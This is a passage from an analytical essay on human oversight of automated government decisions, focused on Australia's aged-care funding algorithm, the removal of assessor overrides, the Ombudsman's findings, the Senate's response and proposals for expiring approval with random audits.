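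The best-known law of the "solely" type is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the rule at issue in the dispute over Austria's jobseeker model. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need the last exception. Green objects that an agency can avoid such a rule by having somebody click "approve". The European Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in its SCHUFA ruling on scores that decision-makers rely on heavily.

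In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy.

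For the tenant, that could mean a letter explaining that she would not have been selected if her recorded hours had been the same every month. She could then check the record, but she still would not know why the agency looks for irregular hours instead of unclaimed allowances.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these and other duties, and neither article sets a share of errors that overseers must catch.

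Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound federal departments since 2019, bases its requirements on a system's likely impact. Officials answer a questionnaire that places a planned system at one of four impact levels, and they must publish the result. At the two highest levels, in the 2021 wording that Green quotes, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a person must make the final decision. Officials are also asked why their department wants to automate, which makes the objective visible, although the department is answering questions about its own project.

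### Whether reviewers catch errors

Most of these rules assume that a person who is allowed to correct software will correct it well. Green finds that most of the research suggests otherwise. People tend to defer to automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit called automation bias. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Job-centre clerks in Poland hardly ever changed an automated result.

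People who override the software's recommendations often make outcomes worse. American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and they have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk scores.

A simple calculation shows how good a reviewer has to be. Suppose software gets a share e of its decisions wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share f of the right ones. Errors fall only if

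e × c > (1 − e) × f.

Whether a human reviewer reduces errors depends partly on how accurate the software already is. For example, a reviewer might correct 40 per cent of wrong decisions and overturn 5 per cent of right ones. If the software gets 300 of 1,000 claims wrong, she corrects 120 errors and introduces 35, so the total falls to 215. If it gets only 100 wrong, she corrects 40 and introduces 45, so the total rises to 105. These totals treat all errors as equally serious. If a wrongful refusal is much worse than a mistaken award, an agency might still want her to overturn refusals.

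Recent experiments mostly support Green's pessimism. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported on 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending choices with a program's advice. They followed a discriminatory program as readily as one built to be fair. In the same year Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky tested people checking facts online. Participants made less effort when the software's confidence was high, but they also gave its predictions too little weight. The best arrangement let the software decide the high-confidence cases and passed the uncertain ones to people, which gives human judgement a real role but a smaller one than most policies give it.

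Reviewers can improve on software's decisions when they have information it lacks. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and software together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But where people alone outperformed the software, combining them brought a gain. Green himself cites a study of Allegheny County's child-welfare score in which staff overrode many of the score's mistakes. Those staff could consult the family's records and had heard what the caller reported. A judge looking at a risk score has no comparable way to know whether the defendant will commit a crime.

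For benefits, I think this distinction matters more than the general average. A caseworker with a payslip can tell that a recorded income is wrong, but she is much less likely to improve a forecast of who will still be unemployed in two years.

Green also raises the political objection that a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty system and then blame the clerk at the end of the process. This objection would hold even if the experimental results were somewhat better. Waldman and Martin's survey suggests that a promise of oversight can by itself win public acceptance.

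### An algorithm that assessors may not overrule

Australia, by contrast, recently removed the override. Its Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, pays for services that help older people stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level and another sets their priority in the queue. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* lists eight funding levels, from 10,731 to 78,106 Australian dollars a year. A mistake of one level can cost a person between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year.

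The funding algorithm assesses, in three layers, what a person can do, how well her current arrangements meet her needs, and which "compounding factors" make her case more complex than similar ones. The second layer contains a value judgement. If a woman can't bathe alone but her husband helps her, she presumably has less unmet need than a widow with the same disability. Whether his unpaid work should reduce her funding is a question about the algorithm's objective, and no assessor could settle it by overriding the result in her case.

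Under early guidance, assessors were to be able to override the tool's result. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers, shows that officials withdrew this power just before the launch. From 1 November 2025, assessors could override the result only to recommend short-term care or a nursing home. They could not move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The override button remained in the software, but the department planned to monitor its use when managing the assessment organisations' contracts.

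Officials gave a legal reason, which was that the Aged Care Act requires decisions on funding levels to follow criteria set in the rules, and in the department's view those rules left no room for a different level. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the relevant rule doesn't mention overrides. He sits on the committee that scrutinises such rules, and he said nothing put before it had suggested that assessors would lose this power. Both could be right, because a rule that prescribes the criteria for each level can exclude other results without using the word "override". If so, the senators let the rule through without seeing what it did, which makes it hard to claim that they approved the arrangement. They also couldn't have read the whole formula, because the rules contain its first two layers but not the regression equations in the third, according to an internal email from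 October 2025.

### The case for consistency

The department had a serious reason for wanting fewer overrides. Many organisations carry out the assessments, under contracts worth 1.5 billion dollars according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. If one organisation is generous and another strict, two people with equal needs receive different amounts because of where they live. Families who argue confidently would also probably win more overrides than people who live alone.

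The budget is also limited. If assessors raised 10,000 people by one level each, at an average of 10,000 dollars per person a year, it would cost 100 million dollars a year, and others would wait longer unless the government added the money. The problem is worse for priority, because moving one person up the queue always moves someone else down. Green's evidence about judges also supports the department.

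But an algorithm can be consistently wrong. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the aged care algorithm repeatedly underestimated how urgent the needs of people with motor neurone disease were, and that the government created a separate priority pathway for them in June 2026. Assessors with the power to override the algorithm could have corrected such cases one at a time. The department could also have noticed overrides clustering around one disease, which would have pointed to a fault in the formula.

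Removing the override may not have removed discretion. HelloCare (2026) describes a Facebook group post in which an assessor admitted adjusting answers to get clients a better result. We can't tell from one post how common this is. If the practice is common, the department has replaced overrides that were visible and explained in writing with altered records, which also corrupt the data it needs to improve the algorithm.

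### A trial of something else

According to Liao, a Senate hearing heard that nobody had tried out the algorithm before the launch. The department points to a 2023 trial that produced 22,002 assessments. Both statements can be true, because the trial collected answers from which officials could build a classification but did not test what would happen when the finished classification decided people's funding.

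Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data, judged whether the data were fit for building a system that would run alongside funding decisions. It called a period without direct funding effects "prudent" before full use. Its brief did not cover whether the system could do without a human decision-maker. It also noted that fewer than 3 per cent of participants had completed certain scales, including those for incontinence and depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them. That is at most about 660 people for each scale.

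The strongest way to validate a tool that assesses care needs would be to record what care people with different needs receive, and then see which of them do well. Hindustan Times reports no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used the assessment answers to estimate how much support a person would need. The algorithm therefore imitates expert opinion, and an assessor who disagrees with it is setting one expert estimate against another. She has met the person, which is a good reason to listen to her, but it doesn't prove that she is right more often.

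### What 132 successful reviews can show

People who disagree with their level have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Liao counts 989 requests since the tool became mandatory, against 170 in the whole previous financial year under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. The remaining 65 are unexplained.

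The department affirmed or changed 224 decisions on review, and changed 59 per cent of them. People ask for a review only when they think their funding is too low and they or a relative have the energy to pursue it, so this figure doesn't measure how often the algorithm is wrong across all its decisions.

If 1,000 of 100,000 decisions are too low, and 132 of the people affected and 92 others see a review through, the success rate is 59 per cent. The rate could be the same if 20,000 decisions were too low but hardly anyone knew how to complain. The figures show that the tool produced many results the department itself would not defend, but not whether it fails one person in a hundred or one in five.

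Other evidence has similar limits. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents providers, has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Those examples may be accurate, but providers earn more when clients receive higher funding, and only a random sample would show how often outcomes are incorrect.

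### The Ombudsman and the Senate

In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating complaints about the assessments, but not the algorithm itself. Critics in HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) found this distinction absurd. His report, published on 26 October, went further than they had feared it would. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life quotes his view that officials "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework" they had created.

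EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the trials and consultations cited by the department concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He called the tool a "technological black box" because the public could not work out how answers became results. He also found that the department had failed to follow two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations on automated decisions, one on plain-language reasons and open algorithms and the other on independent monitoring.

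A year earlier, an official had written in the internal papers that experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". This was technically correct, since anyone can follow a regression equation on paper, but outsiders need access to the equation first. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, and Anderson said it was not yet clear whether experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

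The Australian ombudsman recommended changing the law so that officials could replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. But he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often they were wrong. An override is also worth more when the person using it has clinical training. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays The Guardian's account, reports his finding that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications they were supposed to have.

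On 2 July, before he reported, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, sponsored jointly by the Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent David Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result that understates someone's needs or priority. According to Liao, it would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment. The governing Labor party, which has a majority in the lower house, voted against it.

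The bill targets results that are too low, which fits the view that leaving a frail person without help is worse than funding somebody a little too generously. Overrides would therefore tend to raise spending, so the consistency problem would remain. The department could limit that problem by asking for written reasons, publishing each organisation's override rate and having a second assessor re-examine a random sample.

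The minister responsible, Sam Rae, had said in March that the tool was doing a good job. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that he promised his own oversight mechanism as the bill passed. Assessors can now refer complex cases to the department, but the algorithm still determines the final funding. The government expects another review route, for exceptional circumstances, to begin in January 2027. Anderson doubted that referral was enough, and the department only "noted" his recommendation on overrides.

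In November a Senate committee made 19 recommendations in an interim report, including an immediate change in the law to allow overrides at the point of assessment. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* also reports that at the end of June more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help the government had already approved for them. Overrides could make assessments more accurate, but they would not reduce the number of people waiting.

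The government has commissioned an independent review of the algorithms for funding and priority. It is due in the first half of 2027, by which time the tool will have been setting people's funding for more than a year. If the review examines whether the levels match what people need, it will be the first of these inquiries to assess the tool's objective.

Australia's disability insurance scheme faces a similar choice because it is moving towards computer-guided budgets, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. In 2023 Bill Shorten, then the minister in charge, promised that automation would not replace manual approval. At the time, software proposed a typical package for a person's age and disability, and an official had to approve it and could modify it, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*. Early guidance for the aged-care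 tool contained much the same promise.

### Overseeing the objective

Green explicitly rejects the conclusion that his evidence supports the Australian department's decision to drop the override, because dropping it would leave people with the algorithm's unchecked judgement. He wants the main check to come earlier, before an agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the task, and give evidence that any human oversight it promises will work. The public could read the justification, and a democratic body would have to review and approve it before the agency could use the algorithm.

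For the aged-care tool, officials would have had to defend using expert estimates as the target and explain how they counted a husband's help. They would also have needed evidence that results were better without an override than with one. Following Taylor Fry's advice would have provided some of that evidence. The department could have run the algorithm in the background for six months while assessors made the decisions, then asked independent specialists to examine the cases where the two disagreed.

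Green's proposal would delay good systems as well as bad ones, and delay harms old people waiting for care. The proposal also depends on how seriously the approving body reads what the agency sends it. New Zealand's parliament, for example, rushed its automation law through despite officials' warnings. Finally, a justification describes the system at launch and does not cover a retrained version that may replace it.

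Approval therefore needs to expire, so that the minister has to assemble a majority to keep a system, rather than its critics having to assemble one to stop it. Legislators can turn a deadline into a routine, as Congress did when it overrode the Medicare formula 17 times, so the law could forbid renewal until an independent office has published new measurements. A change to the target variable or the threshold should bring the deadline forward, since it changes the policy parliament approved.

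The measurements have to be made on randomly chosen cases by people who gain nothing from the result. Suppose parliament decides that at most 5 per cent of aged-care decisions may grant too little support. Each year, specialists reassess 400 randomly chosen people without seeing the algorithm's decisions. A system with an error rate of exactly 5 per cent will produce 20 such errors on average, but sometimes 25 by chance. If the law requires suspension at 29 or more errors, that system has about a 3 per cent chance of being suspended needlessly in any year, while a system with a 10 per cent error rate has about a 98 per cent chance of being suspended.

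Parliament should choose the 5 per cent, because the figure is a judgement about how many frail people may go short for the sake of a faster or cheaper process. Statisticians can work out the 29 once members have said how much they mind a needless suspension. This arrangement also meets Tucker's condition that outsiders must be able to monitor the goal.

The law also has to provide for what happens after a system is suspended. If the invented agency stops its rent reviews, it fails to recover some overpayments for a few months and sends tenants fewer letters. But if Australia suspended its aged-care algorithm, thousands of people would still need decisions about their care. Assessors could make those decisions only if they still had the legal authority and enough recent practice in judging people's needs themselves.
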